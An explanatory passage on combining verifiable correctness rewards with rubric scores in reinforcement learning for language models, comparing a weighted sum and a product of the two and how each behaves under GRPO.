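Developers can combine different kinds of reward, as DeepSeek did with two kinds in R1's final stage. Plesner and colleagues cite 2026 reports from Microsoft's AI team and Xiaomi in connection with rewarding style, consistency and length as well as correctness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination did better than either alone. The survey also covers rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematics, which a checker that reads only the final answer would miss.

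Using both rewards on the same answer takes more care. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, and a rubric gives between 0 and 1 for the explanation. A developer could add the two with a weight w on correctness, or multiply them:

sum = w × check + rubric score

product = check × rubric score

With the sum, a right answer is certain to score higher than a wrong one only if w is greater than 1. Even then, if every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO will push the policy towards the best-presented wrong answer. With the product, every wrong answer scores zero, so the rubric only affects how right answers rank. Multiplying is safer here than with a Bradley–Terry score, because a rubric score can't be negative. But with the product, the policy learns nothing from a problem it never solves, while the sum may still reward an attempt with a sound first half, if the judge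 can recognise that the first half is sound.
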